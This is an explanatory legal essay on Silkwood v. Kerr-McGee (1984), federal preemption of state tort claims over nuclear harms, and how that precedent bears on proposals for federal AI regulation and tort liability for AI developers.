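# Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee (1984) and whether federal AI rules should preempt state tort liability

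## The contamination, the verdict and the Supreme Court's decision, 1974 to 1984

In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that exclusive federal control of nuclear safety did not stop an Oklahoma jury from awarding $10 million in punitive damages against the operator of a federally licensed plutonium plant. Plutonium from the plant had contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, in November 1974. She died in a car accident the same month, and her father later sued. The case bears on artificial intelligence because Congress is considering federal rules for AI, and any such statute raises the question of what happens to ordinary lawsuits once a federal regulator is in charge. The Court answered only part of that question. It decided what courts should infer when Congress passes a detailed safety statute without mentioning lawsuits, not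 what Congress should write when it does address them.

These lawsuits fall under tort law, the rules that let an injured person sue whoever caused the harm. Most tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The level of precaution the defendant had to meet is called the standard of care. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm no matter how careful it was. Compensatory damages, which the Silkwood jury called actual damages, cover the plaintiff's loss. Punitive damages are added for especially bad conduct, to punish the defendant and deter others.

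Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, and courts can also infer preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) divides inferred preemption into two kinds. Field preemption applies where federal law occupies a whole area of regulation, and it displaces even state rules that are consistent with the federal ones. Conflict preemption applies where nobody could obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs the purposes of the federal one. *Silkwood* was a dispute about inferred preemption, since the Atomic Energy Act did not mention punitive damages.

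### A field reserved to the federal government

Until 1954 the federal government held a monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build reactors and handle nuclear materials under license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose regulatory work later passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Amendments in 1959 let states take over regulation of some materials but kept the more hazardous ones under the AEC alone. The agency had told Congress that the technical questions were too complex for any state to handle in the foreseeable future.

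Companies hesitated to enter the nuclear industry because they feared that state-law suits over a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report prepared for the NRC, write that Congress wanted to have money ready for the public after an accident and to remove barriers to private investment. As the justices described the scheme in 1984, the government could require a licensee to carry up to $60 million of private insurance. It would then indemnify the licensee (pay its liability) for the next $500 million. The total, $560 million, was the limit of liability for any one accident.

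Claimants still had to establish liability under state tort law, which Congress changed only in limited ways when it amended the act in 1966. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release beyond the site with substantial damage, the AEC could make licensees waive certain defenses, including that they were not at fault. The congressional committee in charge considered replacing state torts with a federal one but rejected the idea.

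In *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), the Supreme Court considered how far federal law barred states from regulating nuclear power. California had stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent method for disposing of high-level waste. Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from limited powers expressly ceded to the states. He nonetheless upheld the moratorium because California's stated purpose was economic. The state's concern was that reactors with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down, which would make nuclear power an unpredictable investment. Federal law would have preempted a moratorium based on safety. Less than nine months later, White wrote the majority opinion in *Silkwood* and had to reconcile the two decisions.

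### Three days in November 1974

Silkwood worked at Kerr-McGee's Cimarron plant near Crescent, Oklahoma, which made plutonium fuel pins for reactors. She was also an elected union negotiator responsible for health and safety, and since September she had been collecting documents to support the union's complaints to the AEC about the plant. The appeals court's ruling, *Silkwood v. the Kerr-McGee Corporation* (Judge Logan, 1981), gives the fullest account of her contamination.

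On November 5, after about three hours of grinding and cleaning plutonium in glove boxes (sealed cabinets with built-in gloves), Silkwood found plutonium on her hand, arm, neck, face and hair and in her nostrils. Staff decontaminated her and sent her home with kits for urine and fecal samples. The next morning, after an hour of paperwork in the laboratory, she found more. On November 7 she arrived at work with high readings, and a company squad then found plutonium in several rooms of her apartment. The worst contamination was in the bathroom and on a package of bologna and cheese in the refrigerator. Her roommate also had plutonium on her. Many of Silkwood's belongings were too contaminated to keep. She died on November 13 in an accident that the courts treated as unrelated.

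Nobody established how the plutonium reached Silkwood. Both sides agreed that it came from the plant, and that her urine samples contained plutonium in a form the body does not excrete, so it must have been added to the samples from outside. There was no evidence of who had put it there. AEC investigators tested the glove box and found no leak. The jury rejected Kerr-McGee's claim that Silkwood had carried the plutonium out herself to embarrass the company. Logan saw no credible evidence that company employees had contaminated her on purpose.

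The evidence on whether Kerr-McGee had obeyed the federal rules was mixed. A company witness conceded that the plant had more plutonium unaccounted for than the NRC allowed (0.522 percent of what it had received, against a limit of 0.5 percent). An NRC official testified that in his view the company was not keeping exposures "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty that applied on top of the numerical limits. But he also said there had been no serious exposures of personnel at the plant, and the agency's investigation of the incident found only one violation, Kerr-McGee's failure to record the dates of two urine samples. Voigt, who had filed a brief for the nuclear industry, stressed in *Actual and Punitive Damages for Exposures Within Regulatory Limits* (1984) that all three exposures fell within the limits for radiation workers, but acknowledged that the one in the apartment exceeded the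 limit for a member of the public.

According to Justice Lewis Powell's dissent, the autopsy found 8.8 nanocuries of plutonium in Silkwood's body, when the AEC permitted a nuclear worker up to 40. Logan put the amount at between 25 and 50 percent of the permitted lifetime burden, more than the 22 percent that Powell's figures imply. An expert for the family testified that the exposure might have led to lung cancer later.

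### The verdict and the first appeal

Bill Silkwood, Karen's father, sued in federal court on behalf of her estate under Oklahoma tort law. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp*, Chief Judge Theis (1979) treated the plutonium's escape from the plant as the issue for trial and did not require the family to prove how it later reached the apartment. He instructed the jurors that federal standards did not bind them in deciding what reasonable care required, and that they could award punitive damages for reckless disregard of other people's rights even without direct evidence of malice. In May 1979 the jury found Kerr-McGee liable in both negligence and strict liability. It awarded $505,000 in actual damages ($500,000 for personal injury and $5,000 for property) and $10 million in punitive damages.

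Kerr-McGee asked Theis to set aside the punitive award, arguing that it had complied with federal regulations. He refused, reasoning that a company required to keep releases as low as reasonably achievable cannot prove compliance simply by staying below a numerical limit.

The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld only the $5,000 award. Judge Logan held that Oklahoma's workers' compensation system, the sole remedy for accidental injuries on the job, covered the $500,000 claim. The evidence was thin, but he found that the only reasonable inference was that all three exposures were connected to Silkwood's work. He struck out the $10 million in punitive damages as preempted. Such damages serve to deter, he reasoned, and an award meant to change how a nuclear plant handles radiation was "no less intrusive than direct legislative acts of the state." Whether Kerr-McGee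 had broken AEC rules made no difference, in his view, because punishing violations was the AEC's job. The Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp*, records that one of the three judges saw no basis for this conclusion in the Atomic Energy Act. The family appealed only the ruling on punitive damages to the Supreme Court.

### How the majority reached its result

Kerr-McGee argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety and therefore barred the punitive damages award. The company reasoned that damages can regulate conduct as effectively as a statute, and that punitive damages are meant to do so. The federal government filed a brief supporting the company, while more than a dozen states supported the family.

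White, joined by Justices Brennan, Rehnquist, Stevens and O'Connor, conceded that exclusive federal regulation, taken alone, might well have ruled out state remedies. But he found no sign that Congress had seriously considered abolishing them in 1954 or 1959, and Congress had provided no federal remedy to replace them. He thought it "difficult to believe" that Congress would remove all recourse to the courts without comment.

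White's main evidence was the Price-Anderson Act. The act did not apply to the Cimarron plant, because the NRC did not require plutonium processors to carry the insurance until 1977, but White thought it showed that Congress assumed injured people could sue under state law. Companies had asked for protection because they expected such suits. The 1957 committee report explained that state law established the rights of injured third parties, and that the act would not interfere until the damages seemed likely to exceed the money available. The 1966 waivers likewise made sense only if there were state-law defenses to waive. Congress had made these choices knowing that the AEC alone set safety standards.

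That argument covered tort suits in general. For punitive damages, White relied on the burden of proof. Punitive damages had long been part of state tort law, and Congress had assumed that state tort law would apply in full unless expressly supplanted, so Kerr-McGee had to show that Congress meant to exclude them. The company could point to no evidence of this, and White had some evidence against it. After the 1966 amendment, the AEC had published a standard form for nuclear insurance and indemnity agreements, and the waivers of defenses in that form did not extend to claims for punitive damages. The agency would have had no reason to exclude such claims if it had believed they were impossible.

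White admitted a "tension" in barring states from regulating nuclear safety while letting their juries award damages under state standards. An operator that faces liability for negligence or strict liability will adjust its conduct, so damages are in effect a form of regulation. He concluded that Congress had chosen "to tolerate whatever tension there was" and that the courts should not undo that choice. Field preemption was therefore the wrong test for radiation damages. To establish preemption, a defendant would have to show an irreconcilable conflict between the federal and state standards, or that applying the state standard frustrated a federal objective.

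White found neither here. Kerr-McGee could pay both a federal fine and a punitive award for the same incident, so the NRC's power to impose civil penalties did not rule out the award. The award also did not obstruct the promotion of nuclear power, because Congress wanted atomic energy promoted only as far as public health and safety allowed. White had already rejected the idea that promotion should come "at all costs" in *Pacific Gas & Electric*.

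White expressly left room for cases in which federal law would preempt damages under state law. The government had argued that the award conflicted with an NRC policy against penalties that put a licensee out of business or impair its ability to operate safely. It offered no evidence for this claim, so White declined to decide whether an award could ever be large enough to create such a conflict. Kerr-McGee could still argue that the evidence did not support punitive damages and that $10 million was excessive, and it made the first argument again when the case returned to the Tenth Circuit.

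### Blackmun: compensation yes, punishment no

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, would have allowed compensatory damages but not punitive damages. He took his test from *Pacific Gas & Electric*, in which the Court had judged California's moratorium by its purpose. He reasoned that compensatory damages are meant to make victims whole and, like the moratorium, affect a plant's precautions only indirectly, so federal law does not preempt them. Punitive damages, in his view, are meant to change behavior, in this case the day-to-day handling of plutonium, which the states may not regulate.

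Blackmun then compared how each kind of award affects a company whose plant follows the federal rules. If the company owes compensation, it can carry on as before and pay for any injuries that result. If it owes punitive damages and carries on as before, it can expect larger and larger awards until it adopts the jury's standard, at which point the state standard has replaced the federal one. The $10 million award was already 100 times the maximum federal fine for a single violation, which Congress had raised from $25,000 to $100,000 since Silkwood's contamination.

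Blackmun dismissed the majority's point about stripping victims of every remedy, because nobody had proposed that; Kerr-McGee's argument in the Supreme Court did not challenge compensation. He also thought White had studied the wrong statute, since Congress's assumptions about state tort law in 1957 could not establish how much of it the Atomic Energy Act had left in place in 1954. If all of it survived, a state judge could presumably shut down a reactor as a nuisance, which Blackmun was sure the majority would not accept. Punitive damages also produced strange results under the Price-Anderson scheme. For liability above $60 million, the federal government would pay them, so the award would no longer deter the company responsible. Above $560 million, where claimants share a fixed sum, punitive awards to some would reduce the compensation of others.

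White's answer to the distinction between compensatory and punitive damages has to be inferred. If negligence verdicts already push a plant toward a state standard, and Congress tolerated that, then it accepted some regulation by jury. This argument has some force, since deterrence is not unique to punitive damages. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the purposes of tort law as a whole. Blackmun's example of a plant that pays compensation and carries on is realistic when the sums are modest, but less so when they are ruinous. But the majority did not answer the nuisance example or the indemnity problem, which Congress took up in its 1988 amendments. Neither dissent dealt with the AEC's standard form, the only document White relied on that mentioned punitive damages by name.

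### Powell: the jury and the agency

Powell wrote for all four dissenters, including Chief Justice Warren Burger. He accepted that a nuclear company could have to pay compensation even when it had done nothing wrong. But he objected to juries deciding what safe operation requires, when Congress had given that task to an expert agency with the power to inspect, fine and revoke licenses. The AEC had cited the Cimarron plant some 75 times for minor violations, none of which it thought worth a fine. It had reviewed the plant's physical security two months before the contamination, and its investigation afterward found no significant violation. Powell argued that the jury inferred gross recklessness from the mere fact that plutonium had escaped and from general testimony about poor training and supervision, and picked a figure that might have been "almost any other amount".

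The jury instructions troubled Powell most. Theis had told jurors that they need not accept federal regulations that "defy human credence" or that fail in their purpose. Powell thought Theis should have told them instead that a company that complied with the regulations cannot have acted with malice or recklessness. He warned that without such a rule, operators could no longer rely on the NRC's oversight, and investors might avoid an energy source the country needed.

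He also accused the majority of reversing the burden of proof. In 1983 the Court had said that states kept only those safety powers that Congress expressly ceded to them, but now the company had to find an express exclusion. The majority did not explain the change, and the authority White cited for putting the burden on Kerr-McGee was a separate opinion Blackmun had written in a 1979 labor case. Amoresano (1985), in *Punitive Damage Award Against Nuclear Power Company Threatens Exclusivity of Federal Control*, sided with the dissenters. He objected that a lay jury could now fine a plant for conduct it thought unsafe, while a state legislature could not forbid the same conduct, and he urged Congress to correct the result.

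White answered part of Powell's complaint by leaving the evidence and the size of the award to the lower courts. That seems right, because a punitive verdict without proof of recklessness is defective under Oklahoma law whatever Congress intended. The weakness of this verdict therefore has little bearing on preemption. Kerr-McGee's compliance with federal rules is a harder issue. The record was mixed, and the duty to keep exposures as low as reasonably achievable was loose enough for a jury to find a breach. The majority never said whether a jury could punish a plant that had obeyed every federal rule.

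## What Congress and the courts did to the rule after 1984

White's Supreme Court opinion had left open whether a jury could punish a plant that obeyed the federal rules. When the case returned to the Tenth Circuit, Kerr-McGee argued that it had substantially complied with those rules, and that compliance ruled out punitive damages even if the rules' existence alone did not. McKay (1985), in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corporation*, rejected this argument for a two-to-one majority. The justices had known that the NRC found only one violation, and both dissents had read White's opinion as allowing punitive damages against a company that complied. McKay also thought it made no sense to let a state set a stricter standard than the federal one and then exempt every plant that met the federal one. Oklahoma law did not help the company either, because the state's courts did not treat compliance with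 a statute as a complete defense to negligence.

McKay found enough evidence of gross negligence for a jury to consider. Karl Morgan, who had directed the government's health physics program at Oak Ridge for 29 years, had testified that the plant was among the worst he had reviewed. The family had also shown that Kerr-McGee could not account for as much as 10.4 kilograms of plutonium between 1972 and 1976. But McKay threw out the $10 million award because Theis had told the jurors that punitive damages must bear some relationship to the injuries inflicted, but had not told them to exclude Silkwood's personal injury. Under Oklahoma's workers' compensation law, that injury could not support damages, so any punitive award had to rest on the $5,000 of contaminated property. McKay ordered a new trial on punitive damages alone. Judge Doyle, who dissented, thought it "atrocious" to try the case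 again after an eleven-week trial.

The second trial never took place because Kerr-McGee settled out of court in August 1986 for $1.38 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*. The Los Angeles Times, in *Huge Jury Awards Seldom Live Up to Their Billing*, reports the same sum and says Silkwood's three children shared $500,000 of it and the rest went to legal and estate fees. The settlement was about 13 percent of the 1979 verdict, and no punitive award against Kerr-McGee survived.

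### The 1988 amendments

Congress rewrote the liability scheme in 1988, mainly because of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. People had filed suits over the accident in both state and federal courts. At the time, the law allowed such claims to be consolidated in federal court only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and Three Mile Island did not qualify. The *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988*, enacted on August 20, extended federal jurisdiction to every nuclear incident.

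The act did this by creating the "public liability action", meaning any suit that asserts legal liability for a nuclear incident. Such a suit counts as arising under federal law, and a defendant sued in state court can move it to federal court. But courts decide it under the law of the state where the incident occurred, "unless such law is inconsistent with the provisions of such section", meaning the section that contains the Price-Anderson scheme (now 42 U.S.C. § 2210). Someone who sues over radiation today therefore brings a federal claim whose content is mostly state tort law.

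Congress also responded to *Silkwood* directly by barring courts from awarding punitive damages over a nuclear incident against anyone for whom the United States must make payments under an indemnity agreement covering that incident. This addresses Blackmun's objection that taxpayers would end up paying a penalty meant for the company. Congress did not adopt his broader view that federal law rules out punitive damages altogether, so a defendant without federal indemnity can still face them.

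The current text in the U.S. Code, *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, shows who has that indemnity and is therefore safe from punitive damages. The Energy Department must indemnify contractors whose work carries a risk of nuclear liability, and the NRC must indemnify licensees that it requires to carry insurance or other financial protection of less than $560 million. Nonprofit educational institutions also have federal indemnity, even though the act exempts them from the insurance requirement. Other licensees with no insurance requirement have no indemnity agreement and remain exposed. Kerr-McGee was in that position in 1974. Since 1977, however, the NRC has required plutonium processors to carry insurance, so the operator of a plant like Cimarron would probably escape punitive damages today.

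Large power reactors appear to be exposed as well. Their operators must buy all the private insurance available on reasonable terms and join a pool that can charge each reactor up to $95.8 million after an accident, a figure the NRC adjusts for inflation. With dozens of reactors in the pool, total coverage is far above $560 million, the level at which the duty to indemnify ends. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the NRC as indemnifying reactor licensees above their liability limit, which would seem to bring them under the ban, but the statute's threshold suggests that the ban doesn't cover them.

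The Third Circuit allowed punitive claims against the operators of Three Mile Island to go ahead under the amended act, as the Environmental Law Reporter's digest *In re TMI* (1995) records. Testimony to the U.S. Senate in 2002 still described NRC licensees' exposure to punitive damages as a matter that could use clarification.

### Which state claims fall inside the federal field

In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court again considered the boundary of the nuclear safety field. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, had complained to her employer and the NRC about radioactive spills that had not been cleaned up. To prove her point, she left one contaminated table as she found it, outlined the spots in red tape and showed them to her supervisor days later. General Electric removed her from the laboratory and eventually dismissed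 her. She sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and the company argued that federal law preempted the claim.

Blackmun, who had dissented in *Silkwood*, wrote for a unanimous Court that it did not. He held that a state law with no safety purpose can still fall within the preempted field, but only if its effect on operators' decisions about radiation safety is "direct and substantial". State minimum wage laws may influence how nuclear plants spend money, but nobody would call them nuclear safety regulations. Making retaliation more expensive might lead an employer to change its safety practices, but Blackmun thought this effect was too indirect to count.

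He reasoned that if Congress had left room for suits over radiation injuries, as *Silkwood* held, it would be "odd, if not irrational" to think it had shut out suits over retaliation, which affect safety decisions much less. But he also acknowledged that damages for radiation injuries "undoubtedly" influence those decisions, and that the 1984 ruling rested in substantial part on legislative history. Together, these remarks suggest that *Silkwood* was an exception. A $10 million punitive verdict over escaped plutonium would probably meet the direct-and-substantial test if a court applied it afresh, but such verdicts stayed outside the preempted field because there was evidence that Congress wanted to allow them.

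### Does a federal radiation limit fix the duty of care?

The 1988 act required courts to borrow state law but did not mention the standard of care. In 1991, in the Three Mile Island litigation, the Third Circuit concluded that any state duty would intrude on federal regulation of nuclear safety, so federal radiation limits had to define the defendants' duty. It later added that juries should not set a new standard in each case. The Seventh Circuit agreed in 1994 and the Eleventh in 1998. In those courts, state law supplies the rest of the claim, but a company that stayed within the federal limits has not breached its duty.

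The Eighth Circuit disagreed with them in October 2024. Two sisters had lived near Coldwater Creek, outside St. Louis, in apartments that flooded with creek water. Doctors diagnosed both with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2018. The sisters blame radioactive waste from uranium processing, some of which the Cotter Corporation bought in the late 1960s and stored beside the creek. Cotter asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the sisters had not adequately alleged a breach of the federal limits. Arnold (2024) refused in *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation*. He wrote that the 1988 text excludes state law only where it is inconsistent with section 2210, which does not mention radiation limits. He also relied on White's statement that a plant might face liability "if it does not conform to state standards", and noted that the NRC had said in 1986 that compliance with its rules was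 not a safe harbor from state tort suits.

Suppose a woman living downstream from a waste site received half the dose that the federal rules allow. She develops cancer and can show that the company could have kept the waste out of the water at little cost. If the site is in Illinois, in the Seventh Circuit, she loses before trial because the company met the federal dose limit, the only standard that applies. If it is across the Mississippi in Missouri, a jury can decide whether a reasonably careful company would have done more. The company may tell the jury that it complied with the limit, but that does not decide the case. She would still have to prove that the radiation caused her cancer, which is harder with a low dose. The comment *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp., Brooding Federal Interests, and Problems of Preemption* supports Arnold's reading but acknowledges that large awards on one side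 of a circuit boundary and nothing on the other are a real drawback.

Cotter asked the Supreme Court to hear its appeal, and the Court invited the federal government's views. In April, Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* that the Eighth Circuit was wrong but that the justices should wait. They counted three circuits that directly conflicted with its ruling. Cotter had counted five, but the government's lawyers read the Sixth Circuit's decision as concerning a filing deadline and the Ninth's remarks as unnecessary to its ruling. The sisters also alleged that Cotter had broken the federal limits, so the disagreement among the circuits might not affect the outcome of their case. The Court declined to hear the appeal on May 18, 2026, and gave no reasons (Nuclear News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination*,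 2026). That leaves Arnold's ruling in force in the Eighth Circuit without endorsing it. The National Law Review concluded that a licensee's exposure to liability now depends partly on location.

On the merits, Sauer and colleagues gave two reasons why *Silkwood* should not control. One is that Kerr-McGee had broken federal rules, with exposures two and a half times the permitted level, so the Court never had to decide whether a state could demand more than federal law did. This is not very convincing, because the evidence of violations was mixed, Theis had told the jurors that federal standards did not bind them, and McKay had rejected the compliance defense even assuming Kerr-McGee could prove it.

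The better reason is that the 1988 act changed the legal setting. State tort law now applies to these suits only because Congress chose to borrow it. The government's lawyers compared this with the statute for offshore drilling platforms, under which courts borrow state law only to fill gaps in federal law. On that view, state law supplies the elements of a negligence claim, such as breach and causation, while federal rules set the standard of care. The lawyers also warned that Arnold's reading would force courts to apply a state standard however badly it disrupted the federal scheme, whereas White had kept an exception for irreconcilable conflicts.

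The wording still favors Arnold. Congress could have excluded state law that was inconsistent with NRC regulations, but it named a single section instead. The Tenth Circuit's approach in a 2010 case about the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado addresses the worry about disruption. The court accepted that federal law outside section 2210 might displace a state standard, but it required the defendants to identify an actual conflict. This would keep White's check without making every federal limit a complete defense.

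### Would White's argument work today?

White had relied heavily on committee reports to determine what Congress expected. The Court has since become more skeptical of basing preemption on purposes that Congress never wrote into law. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), it upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining against a claim that the Atomic Energy Act preempted it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the lead opinion that "some brooding federal interest" should never be enough to displace state law. He also declined to search for the Virginia legislature's hidden motives, although California's purpose had been central to *Pacific Gas & Electric*. Only two justices joined him, and three others agreed with the result but not with all of his reasoning. A majority repeated the "brooding federal interest" phrase a year later in *Kansas v. Garcia*, and Arnold quoted it against Cotter.

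*Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) took the same approach outside nuclear law. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a military contractor in Afghanistan set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured in the blast, sued the contractor, Fluor, for negligent supervision under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit held that federal interests in wartime preempted the suit. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling 6–3 and sent the case back. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that preemption must come from the Constitution or a valid statute, and that neither barred Hencely's claim. An earlier decision, *Boyle* (1988), protected contractors from some suits over equipment built to the government's specifications. Thomas confined it to cases in which the government had directed the conduct at issue, whereas Hencely alleged that Fluor had violated the government's instructions.

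Thomas did not cite *Silkwood*, and a military contractor's position differs from a licensee's. But his reasoning gives some help to people injured by a company that complied with federal limits. He repeated an example from *Boyle* about an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet that specification and also install a safety feature that state law requires. A radiation limit similarly caps what a plant may release without requiring it to release that much.

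Under this approach the Silkwood family would probably still win, with a shorter argument. Kerr-McGee would have to find a provision that displaced damages under state law, and in 1984 there was none, so the family would not need to prove from a committee report that Congress had expected such suits to continue. But if the Court began from its own precedent that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety, the family might have to explain why tort verdicts fall outside that field. A 1957 committee report would be weak support before justices who look for enacted text. The 1966 waivers of defenses would be stronger, because Congress put them in the statute.

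Committee reports would help a company seeking preemption even less. In *Mazzocchio*, the government's lawyers cited a 1987 House report to show that Congress had modeled the public liability action on the offshore drilling law, but Arnold had decided the case without citing any committee report. Some justices still defend inferred preemption. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissented in *Hencely*, arguing that the Constitution gives war powers to the federal government alone and so bars state tort suits that intrude on combat operations, even if no statute mentions such suits.

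## How writers on AI liability use the nuclear precedent, 2023 to 2026

Writers on AI liability often compare AI with nuclear power, but most of them draw on the Price-Anderson Act and hardly any use *Silkwood*. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) models a liability scheme for AI on the act without citing *Silkwood*. Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) explains the act using *Pacific Gas & Electric* and *Duke Power*, the 1978 case that upheld the act's limit on liability, but not *Silkwood*. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers, has chapters on negligence, products liability and strict liability but none on preemption.

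Lawyers who write about AI and preemption can cite cases other than *Silkwood*. Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) relies on *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court refused to infer that federal drug-labeling law displaced state tort claims. That choice is sensible because a drug sold in every state resembles an AI model more than a plutonium plant does. Hung notes that the federal drug scheme was extensive but not exclusive. *Silkwood* goes further, because tort suits survived there even though federal control of nuclear safety was exclusive. *Tort Law in the Regulatory Age*, an older law review article, cites *Silkwood* more narrowly, as a case in which the Court declined to preempt state tort law where no federal remedy existed.

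Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even someone working only from public sources. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson argue that this rule may cover the output of an AI model. If so, the act may preempt state laws that make developers liable for nuclear harms, such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. They point out that the act has no savings clause, but White found in *Silkwood* that damages suits had survived without one. Someone injured by a radiological weapon built with a model's help could cite that finding. The developer could answer that White's evidence concerned radiation injuries from the nuclear industry, whereas the secrecy rules serve a different purpose.

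### The case for keeping tort suits alongside regulation

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would keep both regulation and tort law, though they would choose regulation if they could have only one. Courts judge each case after the harm has happened, so they can take account of technology that the regulator's rules did not anticipate. Companies also find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than a single agency. And a developer that breaks a federal rule risks paying damages as well as a fine, which matters most when the regulator has trouble detecting violations.

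Their remaining argument is that tort law can reward care beyond the legal minimum, because courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. In one of their examples, a company's researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Federal rules might require such a test without covering the security of the computers used for it. If other developers routinely isolated their test computers, the owners of the damaged machines could use that practice as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence suit. They would recover nothing if compliance with federal rules were a complete defense.

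Preserving tort suits is not enough, because in the federal circuits where radiation limits define a nuclear company's duty, a company gains no further protection from liability by doing better than the limit requires.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to rely much more heavily on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, he argued that liability directly addresses the main problem with frontier AI, which is that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits while people who never agreed to the risk bear most of it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current law has two gaps: it requires plaintiffs to prove negligence, and it greatly limits punitive damages. He would replace the negligence requirement with strict liability.

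The second gap matters because compensatory damages stop deterring additional harm once the harm is large enough. An essay in *Noema* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The award would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company has no financial reason to care whether one million or ten million people die. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to "pull forward" liability for such catastrophes by adding punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can pay. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

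Suppose that releasing a model with a certain flaw carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million. But a developer worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its expected liability for the disaster is only $50,000. Suppose the same flaw also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a much smaller accident. If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer's expected liability rises by $10 million, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

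Like Weil's proposal, the *Silkwood* verdict combined a large punitive award with a modest loss from a very dangerous technology. But the Oklahoma jury was punishing recklessness, whereas Weil wants damages to reflect risk. His approach could answer Justice Powell's complaint that the jury might have picked almost any figure, but only if courts had credible estimates of how likely the disaster was. In the example, raising that probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand raises the award from $1 billion to $10 billion, and experts on AI risk disagree by far more than a factor of ten.

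Weil acknowledges other limits in *The limits of liability* (2024). The method fails if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. Liability also does little about election interference, underinvestment in safety research that any company could copy, or governments that use AI themselves. Strict rules in one country may also push development to another.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends ordinary negligence against proposals like Weil's for strict liability. A general-purpose model can bring large benefits to people who never pay its developer. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harms without crediting it for those benefits, and so may discourage releases that are good for society overall. Under negligence, a court asks whether the developer acted reasonably, and can consider both the harms and the benefits.

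Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend negligence law in two ways. First, developers would owe a duty of care for economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, for example by defrauding someone. Second, when a model does something close to a crime or an intentional tort, or plainly performs less safely than people could legitimately expect, the case could go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. In *Silkwood*, Theis similarly did not make the family prove how the plutonium got from the plant to the apartment.

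Even so, Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone would be partly counterproductive. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so the threat of lawsuits discourages it from investigating. Society depends on developers to find these dangers, so he calls for regulators or independent experts with the power to check that they do. This is a strong argument for adding regulation, but it doesn't justify removing tort suits once a regulator can compel the testing.

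### The case for federal control

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examined how Congress had divided authority over earlier technologies. They found that Congress usually preempted state law to stop conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain a single outlier state, or to draw on federal expertise. Nuclear power is one of their examples of the last reason. The NRC keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear facility, and few state agencies could do comparable work.

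They think the argument from expertise applies best to developing general-purpose models and to extreme risks such as biological weapons. Model development is also a national market, since building a model costs a great deal and serving each additional customer costs little. They expect states to know more about local conditions when AI is used in housing or insurance. They also warn that a single national regulator can become a bottleneck, a criticism the NRC has faced.

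These arguments mostly concern state statutes and regulations. They also apply to tort suits to the extent that damages change what companies do, an effect White conceded in *Silkwood*. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over whether a developer must pay when a criminal misuses its model, as they already differ over whether gun manufacturers must pay for mass shootings. A developer that offers the same model everywhere may have to design it for the state where liability is broadest. Kerr-McGee did not have this problem with its Cimarron plant in Oklahoma, where it only had to satisfy that state's juries.

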